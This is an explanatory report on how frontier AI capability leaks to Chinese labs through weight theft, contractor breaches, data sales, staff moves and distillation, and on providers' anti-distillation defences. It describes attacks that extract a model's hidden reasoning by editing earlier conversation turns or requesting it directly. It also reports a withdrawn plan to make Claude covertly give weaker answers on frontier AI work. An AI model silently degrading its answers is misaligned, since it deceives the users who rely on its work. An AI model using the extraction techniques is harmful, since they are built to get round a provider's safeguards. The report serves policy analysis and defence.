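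Using a stolen model privately takes far fewer chips than serving customers. An intelligence agency could do a lot of network hacking with a single group of 32 chips. A lab that wanted to train its own model on the stolen model's output could generate 0.3 trillion tokens, the amount of copied text in the earlier budget, in about six days on 750 chips. A chip shortage would therefore stop a thief from competing with the model's owner for customers, but the stolen model would still be useful.

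A thief who steals a model doesn't get the developer's later improvements. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that successive releases often share the same pretrained base and improve through post-training alone, and gives Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 as an example. Anthropic launched those two about two months apart, so a thief who took the first would soon have had an outdated product and would have needed to steal again. The stolen weights would stay useful for longer as a base for the thief's own post-training, especially to a lab that cannot pretrain a model of that quality itself.

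### How well American labs protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sets out the usual scheme for judging how well a lab protects its model weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a lab at that level could probably stop.

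| Level | Strongest attacker the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The most capable state agencies in their top-priority operations |

SL5 is a large step up from SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of detailed requirements from 2026, assumes attackers have "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art".

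Labs do not publish their security levels, so outsiders depend on leaks and estimates. In December 2026, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter who said the leading labs were at SL3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify this, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, the labs would probably fail to stop a Chinese agency that made the theft a priority, and those just below SL3 might not reliably stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee.

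Weights are vulnerable partly because people need to work with them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that labs will probably come to keep them only in data centres.

No one has publicly confirmed that a Chinese actor has stolen the weights of an American frontier model. This is only modest reassurance, because the owner may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff that a hacker had accessed its internal messages, but it did not tell the public or the FBI. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from a New York Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker took details of OpenAI's designs from a staff forum but did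 not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to any foreign state.

The alleged copying campaigns are weak evidence that Chinese labs do not have stolen weights. If Alibaba had the weights of Claude Opus 4.6, it could have generated reasoning traces on its own chips, without the thousands of fake accounts that Anthropic describes. But Chinese intelligence agencies could hold stolen weights without sharing them with companies, so we can infer little from the campaigns about what those agencies have.

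### Expert examples and practice environments

The examples that experts write and the answers they mark are scarcer than bulk text, which is hardly worth stealing. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature from 凤凰网, reports that AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like, because no program can check a financial analysis or an advertisement as it can check code. One of these professionals joined a project in which several hundred people spent hours on each task, making up a question that a user might ask, writing an ideal answer, and listing in detail what made it ideal.

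Labs also buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning. In ChinaTalk's example, a lab wants its model to make better PowerPoint slides. A data company builds a copy of PowerPoint that the model can operate and hires consultants and designers to write a scoring guide. The model makes slides repeatedly and is rewarded for the ones that score well. For programming, a data company can buy a firm's code history, put back a bug that the firm's engineers once fixed, and test whether the model can fix it.

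A lab can reuse such an environment with later models, but it has to generate all the attempts itself, so an environment is of little use to a lab without chips.

ChinaTalk argues that ready-made environments save Chinese labs a lot of computing power, because new environments often contain faults or reward the wrong behaviour, and a lab may discover this only after wasting a training run. Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know these products work. ChinaTalk also cites a study in which generating the model's attempts at tasks took more than 70% of the time in reinforcement learning. Generation depends on fast memory, which Chinese chips particularly lack.

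However, the 70% is the share of time that a lab spends generating attempts, and a proven environment saves only the part that the lab would have wasted. Tasks also have to suit the particular model, as ChinaTalk notes, and those that suited Claude may be too hard for a weaker model to learn from. The saving is probably real, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

These products lose value as models improve. A set of slide-making tasks is worth buying while models make bad slides, but once they make good ones, a lab can have a strong model write the tasks. Data companies therefore have a reason to sell each product quickly and to as many customers as they can. American labs sometimes pay four or five times the normal price to be the only buyer, according to ChinaTalk. Even then, the data company's staff can avoid repeating their mistakes when they build something similar for a Chinese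 customer.

### Leaks from data contractors

Data contractors are an attractive target because several competing labs use the same ones. Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites Reuters reporting that Google planned to stop using the contractor Scale AI after Meta, a Google rival, invested in it, because labs worried that their plans would leak. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale had kept large customers' confidential project files in online documents that anyone with the link could open.

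The most serious known case is a breach at Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that many developers use to connect their software to AI models. Mercor confirmed that the attack caused the breach and may have exposed company and user data, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026).

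A criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March to have taken 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. It posted samples that included internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, but Mercor has not confirmed that the samples are genuine or how much the group took, according to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. The size is a poor guide to the data's value, because 4,000 hours of interview video, at about a gigabyte an hour, would fill 4 terabytes without containing any training examples.

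After the breach at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The labs may have worried less about individual training examples than about what a collection of them reveals, such as which skills a lab is working on and how it grades answers.

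Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged asking price of US$1 million for the stolen data, without exclusive rights. Mercor pays its contractors more than US$1.5 million a day, so the data could be a bargain if it includes a good share of their work. Kannegieter acknowledges that outsiders don't know how much of that work it includes. He expects Chinese labs to try to get the data, but he bases this on the distillation allegations, and there is no public evidence that any Chinese lab bought it.

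An outsider can also get this information by taking a job as a contractor. Former Mercor employees told Forbes that North Korean operatives had used stolen identities to get such jobs, according to CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa?*. Some of these operatives worked on projects for Anthropic and other American labs and could see what training data the labs were collecting. China could use the same method, although these accounts concern only North Korea.

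### Data that Chinese labs can buy

Chinese labs have little need to steal this kind of data, because American companies sell it to them. Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing work with Chinese companies including Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance, according to documents obtained by Forbes and described in Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. Some contracts cover ready-made datasets that the seller can sell to any number of buyers. These sales are currently lawful. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies with Chinese customers and saw data indicating that Mercor had sold programming environments to Alibaba.

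Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about US$500 million a year with American data companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, this rough figure came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who based it on Tencent and ByteDance executives' estimates of the market's size. The sales that Forbes could tie to particular companies are much smaller. AfterQuery gets at least US$50 million a year from Chinese customers, and Mercor got about 2% of its revenue from them in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor's revenue for the whole first half was US$614 million, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, so its Chinese sales in that quarter were less than about US$12 million.

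If the estimate of US$500 million is right, each of the six labs spends an average of US$83 million a year on data. At US$2 an hour, that would rent about twenty times the H100 time that Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2. The labs may be spending this much partly because they cannot spend the money on chips, but they would be unlikely to do so if the data made little difference to their models.

Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an American campaign group that wants to restrict sales of AI data to China, sees a gap in US policy. In a report described in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), it argues that "what once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased." The group points out that Surge has worked for the US Air Force and Army while reportedly supplying Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes that label.

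Some of the criticism comes from competitors. The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI attacked Mercor over its Chinese sales, and Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor still plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

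### China's own restricted data

China's government and companies also hold data that foreign labs cannot get, such as official records, factory measurements and surveillance footage. Some people argue that this data could make up for a shortage of chips.

A lab that is short of chips could train on only a tiny part of the available surveillance footage, because each token takes the same computing power to learn from, whatever its source. If a lab took one frame per second from a surveillance camera and turned each frame into 250 tokens, one camera would produce 21.6 million tokens a day. A million cameras would produce 21.6 trillion a day, more than the entire text on which Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2. Most of this footage would also be repetitive, showing much the same streets from one day to the next.

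Data makes up for a lack of chips only if a model learns more from each token, and that depends on what the model is for. Factory data could help a model that runs machinery, and hospital records could help one that reads scans. Neither helps a model much with writing software or proving theorems, the skills in which Chinese labs most want to match American labs.

Companies also can't always use the data they have, because privacy and secrecy rules cover much of it and someone has to clean and label it first. In 2025, the Barron's article *China's New AI Niche Could Upend Global Tech Investing* described a growing shortage in China of industry-specific data that companies could lawfully use.

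The labs' behaviour also counts against the argument. They reportedly spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on American data, and SenseTime, a company known for face recognition, allegedly bought transcripts of Claude sessions. Domestic data may give China an advantage in industrial AI or surveillance, but there is little sign that it reduces the number of chips needed for a general frontier model.

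### Stolen know-how and the Ding case

Know-how is harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights in a few well-protected places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some methods can be learned from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The RAND paper adapts the five-level scheme to such secrets and lists 44 ways to steal them.

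The best-documented theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Reports of the number of files range from more than 500 to more than 1,000, and prosecutors at his trial presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. That much plain text is about 6 megabytes, less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model, so a company that watches only for large transfers would miss it.

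While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and founded his own company, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, the judge sentenced him to one day short of a year in prison for the thefts. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese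 entities tied to Ding, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

The case establishes that a Google employee took valuable secrets and hoped to build a Chinese business on them. News reports of the trial mention investor meetings and a business plan, but no working Chinese system based on the files. The files would have been most useful to someone who already had thousands of chips and wanted to get more work out of them. Details of particular Google chips go out of date when Google replaces the chips, but methods for coordinating a large cluster stay useful longer.

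### Staff who change jobs and research that anyone can read

Most know-how moves without any crime. Chinese companies recruit openly in Silicon Valley, where ByteDance has several teams. PYMNTS's *China Turns to Silicon Valley to Bolster Homegrown AI Firms* cites a Financial Times report in which a former OpenAI researcher described a flood of messages from Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Meituan. An engineer who changes jobs isn't allowed to take documents but still remembers which experiments failed. This knowledge probably stays useful for a year or two, until the new employer has learned more from its own experience.

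American labs could not easily prevent this. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that federal and California law does not let OpenAI refuse to employ people because of their nationality. Policy researchers also warned that keeping foreign talent out could slow American AI considerably.

Published research spreads know-how more widely than leaks do, but American labs can use it as easily as Chinese ones, so it saves everyone computing power without closing the gap. A leaked secret helps a lagging lab catch up because the leading lab already has it.

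### Whether methods are worth more than data

If a brief conversation can convey an important idea, a short list of a lab's best methods might be worth more than any dataset. A method that makes training three times as efficient has the same effect as tripling the number of chips used for it. The method also works for every later model, while a dataset becomes less useful as models improve.

DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, however, suggests that a lab with a small model and few chips would have gained more from R1's data than from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this. Training on R1's samples improved the model far more than applying the method did. But DeepSeek had produced those samples by applying similar methods to a much larger model, and a lab with enough chips could use those methods to produce new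 data whenever it liked.

Secrets also lose value as other labs find the same thing or publish something better. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining its training method, and DeepSeek published a working one four months later. Estimates of general progress by Amodei and by Ho and colleagues imply that the whole field would become three times as efficient in about 10 to 13 months anyway. Stealing a method that triples efficiency on the day it was invented would therefore save a lab at most about that much time.

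DeepSeek's method for training a reasoning model has been public since January 2025. More than a year later, according to Anthropic, several Chinese labs were still collecting millions of examples of Claude's reasoning. If that is right, they wanted the data even though they knew how to train a reasoning model, presumably because producing it themselves would have taken chips they preferred to use for something else.

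## What providers do to stop copying, and how well it works

Providers put most of their effort into protecting their models' reasoning, which copiers have tried hardest to get. They also look for the accounts behind copying campaigns and close them. Researchers are testing ways to change a model's text so that another model trained on it learns less. Most of the published results come from the people who built the defences, so they deserve some caution.

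### Hiding the reasoning

A developer who uses Claude through its API (the interface that lets programs send requests to a model) never sees its raw reasoning. Anthropic returns a summary or, by default on many models, no reasoning text. But Claude needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API also gives the developer an encrypted copy, called a thinking block. The developer's program can't read the block, but sends it back with the rest of the conversation in the next request.

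According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, copiers commonly edited earlier parts of a conversation, which could lead Claude to reveal a block's contents. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same tools, earlier messages and standing instructions that produced it. If anything has changed, the API rejects the request, unless the developer has chosen to have the block removed and let Claude answer without it.

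Anthropic first applied this check to API accounts created since 31 August 2026, because it saw the most abuse among new accounts. On its newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every account. On those two models and two others, a block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for a banned copier to carry on with collected transcripts. Older Claude models cannot read the blocks that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 produce, according to Anthropic's developer documentation.

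Honest developers edit earlier messages too. A coding agent that works for hours builds up more text than the model can handle, so its software often replaces older messages with a summary. The check detects the change and rejects the next request. Anthropic offers its own summarising tool, but developers have to rewrite their software to use it. Developers who have blocks removed instead are not billed for them, but they may pay for many more output tokens. Leaving the conversation unchanged also lets the API reuse earlier computation, which makes replies cheaper and faster.

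OpenAI has built similar protections. If a user edits an earlier message, its API drops the reasoning that followed, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, also check whether the model's instructions to outside tools contain its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test of these protections. Automated attackers that adapted their methods tried to recover reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held, a copier who wanted 100,000 traces would need about 185,000 attempts against the first model and 50 million against the second, which would be much easier to notice. But OpenAI ran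 the test itself, and real copiers may try attacks that the test did not include.

OpenAI also studied how much the hidden reasoning adds to what customers can already see. It started with copies of the same pretrained model, trained them as student models on coding and defensive security work, then gave them a little reinforcement learning. Students trained on the teacher's exact traces did better than those trained on summaries, O’Shei reports. In *The Distillation Game*, the gain from traces was large on school arithmetic but small on harder problems, so how much hiding the reasoning hinders copying depends on the task.

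O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. A trace often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so hiding it could let a failure continue longer. Summaries meet some of this need, but a developer who sees only the summary can't tell whether it left out the step that mattered.

### Finding and stopping copiers

Some copiers ask the model, directly or indirectly, to write out its reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect these requests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. In a typical two-stage system, a program that needs little computing power checks every request and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate program. If the first wrongly flags 2% of innocent requests and the second wrongly confirms 4% of those, the system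 blocks only 0.08% of innocent requests.

Anthropic says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even a rate this low can affect many honest users when copying is rare. If a million requests included 1,000 extraction attempts and the classifier caught 950, a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean it also blocked 999 innocent requests, slightly more than half of everything it blocked. The real share may be much smaller, since 0.1% is an upper limit and extraction attempts may be more common than assumed here.

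Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The charge applies only to categories where the company measures a false positive rate below 0.1%. It makes repeated attempts expensive for copiers, but innocent developers may also pay for requests blocked by mistake.

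A classifier that reads one request at a time can miss a campaign spread over thousands of accounts. Anthropic therefore compares accounts, looking for similar wording and timing and related payment methods, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. This should help with campaigns like the one Anthropic attributes to Moonshot, in which the average account sent only a few dozen requests in ten days.

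Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, often less than two hours after a campaign began, Radar Digital reports. That is a small share of its bans overall. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, for all causes. Quick bans limit large campaigns much better than small ones. At the average daily rate that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, two hours would yield about 130,000 exchanges, while the s1 researchers needed only 1,000 reasoning traces. (A new campaign would probably start more slowly than Alibaba's average.)

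In February, the company also introduced stronger identity checks for education, research and start-up accounts, which it considers high-risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The checks burden students, academics and new companies, some of whom will find it harder than a large firm to prove who they are. They also do little to stop resellers from collecting genuine customers' transcripts.

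### Limiting help with rival models

A lab can also use a model as an engineer, to write training software or suggest a better design. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would give less effective help with frontier model development, including work on pretraining, large training clusters and AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage from the document that Anthropic published with the models. To do this, Anthropic planned to alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal signals while it ran, or add a small set of retrained weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

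Unlike the company's other safeguards, these limits would have been hidden from users. A copier may take longer to react to a hidden limit than to an open refusal. But every engineer who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether Claude made a mistake or Anthropic weakened the answer on purpose. The 0.03% estimate doesn't count this loss of trust, which can affect even people whose answers are never weakened. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies, and reports that Anthropic walked back the policy after widespread outrage from researchers.

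### What Anthropic's October figures measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on 12 October 2026, gives the company's first estimate of how well its defences work together. On early evidence, Anthropic estimates that the new methods reduced the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times reports more specifically that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

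Anthropic measured this decline itself, on its own platform, and can count only the extraction it detects, so the count would also have fallen if copiers had become better at hiding. Some of the decline is probably real, because the company closed a method it knew copiers used. But copiers may have moved to another provider instead of giving up, as KultureGeek points out. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the new protections, and that it does not know how long the results will last.

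Even a tenfold or hundredfold reduction in the data collected might not make copying useless. If defences reduced a campaign the size of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges by that much, the copier would still collect the equivalent of 1.5 to 15 million. As a rough comparison, DeepSeek trained its six student models on about 800,000 samples.

Training a student on fewer tokens also doesn't reduce its ability proportionally, as the s1 experiment showed. A copier who can get only one trace in a hundred could therefore keep much of the benefit by choosing questions carefully. A shortage of traces might do more damage for long software tasks, which vary much more than exam problems. Nobody has published a test that compares students trained before and after Anthropic introduced its defences. Such a test would measure the effect of the defences much better than a token count does.

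The figure also leaves out the grades, tasks and tests that some labs allegedly got from Claude. A lab can use these in reinforcement learning without seeing any of the hidden reasoning.

Anthropic describes its classifiers as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons". That level of robustness may be more useful against copying, because a copier usually needs thousands of successful requests, while one could be enough for someone who wants a dangerous recipe. A filter that stops 99% of attempts therefore still makes a copier's work much harder. Anthropic also says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from these networks, The Tribune reports. The company may gain more by keeping its lead than it lost in revenue.

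Google has published less about how well its defences work. It has mainly claimed that it protected Gemini's full reasoning during the campaign it reported in February. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working together against copying. Cooperation should help most against proxy networks that use several companies' models, since each company sees only its own part of the traffic.

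### Text that teaches a student less

A provider that wants to show its model's reasoning could alter the text so that it is less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced the best-known method, which changes how the teacher picks each token. Before the teacher turns its scores into probabilities, the method adds a term to the score zᵢ of each possible next token i:

z′ᵢ = zᵢ + λaᵢ

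Here aᵢ is an estimate of how much training on text that contains token i would harm a student model, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it calculates aᵢ with one of its own models as a stand-in.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 50%, 45% and 5%. Training on the second would harm a student, so the method adds 0.7 to its score. The probabilities become 34%, 62% and 3%. The teacher now usually picks the second token, which was originally almost as likely as the first, so the text still makes sense. Over thousands of tokens, many such choices make the trace a poor training example.

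In the paper's experiments on two datasets, students learned significantly less from these traces than from ordinary ones when the teacher's accuracy was the same. But accuracy doesn't capture everything an honest user loses. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that the altered traces contain irregular tokens, incoherent passages and grammatical errors. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives an example in which the reasoning switches between languages. Someone checking the model's work would find such a trace hard to use, and a copier would notice that something was wrong.

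Later methods try to keep the text readable:

- DOGe retrains the last layer of the teacher. This preserves the teacher's reasoning but lowers students' performance by only 4.38%, according to *Answer-then-Edit*, which proposes a competing method.
- *Answer-then-Edit* leaves the teacher's answer alone and makes the presentation of its reasoning more complicated, to draw the student's attention away from the underlying steps.
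- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) removes steps that are important for a student but redundant for a human reader, because other parts of the trace already cover their content. It hindered four small student models, of 1 to 3 billion weights, on three sets of test questions without reducing the teacher's performance.
- *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace while keeping its information. It draws attention to the teacher's "self-talk", which conveys little reasoning but which a student finds hard to predict.

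Self-talk matters so much partly because of how fine-tuning calculates loss. A token to which the student gave a 5% probability adds 3.0 to the loss, while one it gave 90% adds only 0.1. A few surprising phrases can therefore account for a large part of what training corrects, even if a human reader would skip them.

These methods look weaker when outsiders test them or when the copier adapts. *DistillGuard* (2026) concludes that current defences fail even against a naive copier, but it tested only one teacher and one student, both from the Qwen family, which may have made copying easier. *The Distillation Game* points out that researchers usually test a defence on a student that trains on everything it receives, while a real copier can keep only the useful parts. It treats the problem as a game in which each side chooses its best response to the other. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation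 Defense?* (2026) adds that researchers can overestimate a defence if they do not first state what the attacker can see and do.

Some defences survive a simple countermeasure. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), changing the style of the reasoning traces still lowered student models' scores on school arithmetic after a paraphrasing program had reworded the traces. Reinforcement learning after imitation is a more serious problem. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defences lose their effect once the student model has this further training. The tests used small models, but large labs normally add reinforcement learning too, so a defence that works only before that stage would delay them very little.

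### Marks that can reveal copying later

A provider can also watermark its model's text so that it can later test whether a rival trained on that text. In a common form of watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, and the provider slightly raises the scores of the tokens in one half. The text looks ordinary to readers, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which make up about half of unmarked text and more than half of marked text.

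If n tokens include m favoured ones, a standard test computes

z = (m − n/2) / (√n / 2)

A student that trains on marked text may pick up a slight preference for the same tokens. Suppose that 53% of its tokens are favoured ones. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, z is 1.9, which chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, z is 6, which chance would produce about once in a billion samples. The provider can therefore detect even a faint mark if it can collect enough of the student's text. (The calculation treats the tokens as independent, so repeated phrases would make it too confident.)

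Honest users get slightly worse answers because the watermark sometimes leads the model to choose a less suitable word. There is less room for a watermark in code and mathematics, the subjects copiers care about most, because often only one token is correct. Training the copy on other data may also weaken the watermark.

A watermark does not stop copying or show how the text reached the student model. If a mark from OpenAI's text appeared in one of DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek could have collected the text deliberately or, as it says, picked it up from web pages. A provider would get stronger evidence by using a different watermark key for each suspicious group of accounts, because a match would then point to the text those accounts received.

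### Why protection is hard to complete

A customer who pays for a corrected program or a worked solution receives the kind of example that developers use for fine-tuning. The provider can hide how the model reached the answer, but it has to give the customer the answer itself. OpenAI's study used final responses, reasoning summaries and tool interactions as its baseline for distillation, because customers normally see all of them. *The Distillation Game* makes the general point that richer outputs also give a copier more to learn from.

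Agents expose more of their work than chatbots do. When a coding agent runs on a customer's computer, the customer's software must execute each command and return the result. The customer can therefore record which files the agent opened, what it changed and which tests it ran, even if the provider hides all the reasoning. The ability to complete long coding tasks is among those Alibaba allegedly sought most, so hiding the reasoning protects only part of what copiers want.

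No single provider can solve the problem, because a copier needs only one good source. Suppose three companies sell models of similar quality, and two of them cut extraction by 99%. The copier can use the third and lose very little. A provider's defences can therefore set a copier back by at most the difference in ability between the protected model and the best model that is still easy to copy. Anthropic faces the same problem among its own models, which is one reason to stop older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of newer ones. Its defences also have to cover every company that sells access to Claude, and its check on thinking blocks applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own.

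Anthropic says that model developers and cloud platforms need to cooperate across the industry, according to The Tribune, but competition makes this harder. A provider that shows more of its model's reasoning and asks fewer questions at sign-up appeals more to honest developers. It gets all of that extra business, while its rivals share the harm if a copier also benefits, so the least careful company has the least reason to cooperate.

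Defences on closed models cannot stop a copier from using distillation to reach the level of the best open-weight model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train on its full reasoning, and its developer cannot detect this or alter the text the model produces. But the strongest open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so defences on closed models can still keep the newest abilities from a copier for a time.

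## Whether law can control data and model knowledge as it controls chips

A provider can ban an account, but it can't fine a company in Beijing or stop it from buying chips, which a government can at least try to do. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and some officials and lawyers now want it to act as firmly against copying. Chips are easier to control because they are heavy, expensive and made in very few factories.

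### Why chips are easier to control than files

| | Who can supply it | Cost of one more copy | How easily outsiders can detect a transfer | Can anyone undo it? | Can anyone cut off use later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few designers, most of which rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC | Tens of thousands of dollars | Fairly easily in large data centres, with difficulty after resale | Sometimes, by seizing them | Yes if rented, hardly if owned |
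| Model outputs | A few frontier developers, several cloud platforms and many resellers | Almost nothing | The provider sees the requests, but often not who ends up with the text | No | Yes for new answers, no for old ones |
| Weights | The developer and the companies that host its models | Almost nothing | The owner may notice a very large file leaving its network | No | No |
| Datasets | Many data companies and their contractors | Almost nothing | Rarely, unless a buyer or seller talks | No | No |
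| Know-how | Thousands of employees | A conversation | Almost never | No | No, though it goes out of date |

A large shipment of chips is hard to hide. Installed in the usual servers, which hold eight chips each, 750 H100s weigh about 12 tonnes and draw nearly a megawatt. The 0.3 trillion tokens of copied text in the earlier budget would take a little over a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.

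An imperfect control also does much more good with chips than with files. Suppose the authorities stop 99% of all attempts. A company that orders 10,000 chips then receives about 100 and can do roughly a hundredth of the work. But if thieves make 100 separate attempts to steal a model's weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and one success is enough, because the thief can then copy the file freely.

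Model outputs are harder to control than chips but easier to control than stolen files. A single answer is of little use, so a copier has to make thousands of requests, and do so again whenever the provider releases a better model. The provider can refuse any of these requests, much as the owner of a data centre can stop renting out its chips. But in the s1 experiment, 1,000 well-chosen traces were enough to improve a model substantially, so a control on outputs has to stop a much larger share of transfers than a control on chips does.

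Know-how is the hardest to control, because courts cannot punish an engineer for remembering something. California, where most leading American labs are based, also does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

### How well the chip controls work

Advanced chips also get past export controls in large numbers. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little outsiders know about the trade. If those 140,000 chips were H100s, a tenth of them working together could repeat the pretraining of Kimi K2 in about six days.

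US prosecutors have brought some large chip-smuggling cases. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least US$160 million of H100 and H200 chips, in part by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people over servers that allegedly went to China through a South-East Asian company. According to the prosecutors, the defendants set up dummy servers for inspectors to find. Smugglers can defeat chip inspections, but only with a lot of effort. Copied model answers are not physical goods, so inspectors can't search a warehouse for them.

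Enforcement can be slow. In 2024 US authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company operating across South-East Asia, on suspicion of diverting AI chips to China. The Commerce Department did not add it to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. Listed companies need a licence to buy American goods and technology, and the department usually refuses to grant one. Before that day the department had added nobody since October 2025, according to Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens*, which also points out that a listing does not prove a crime.

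The same decision covered six other companies, including Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. The department cited a risk that the seven would divert advanced chips but did not describe any specific violation by Apex. Alibaba said Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

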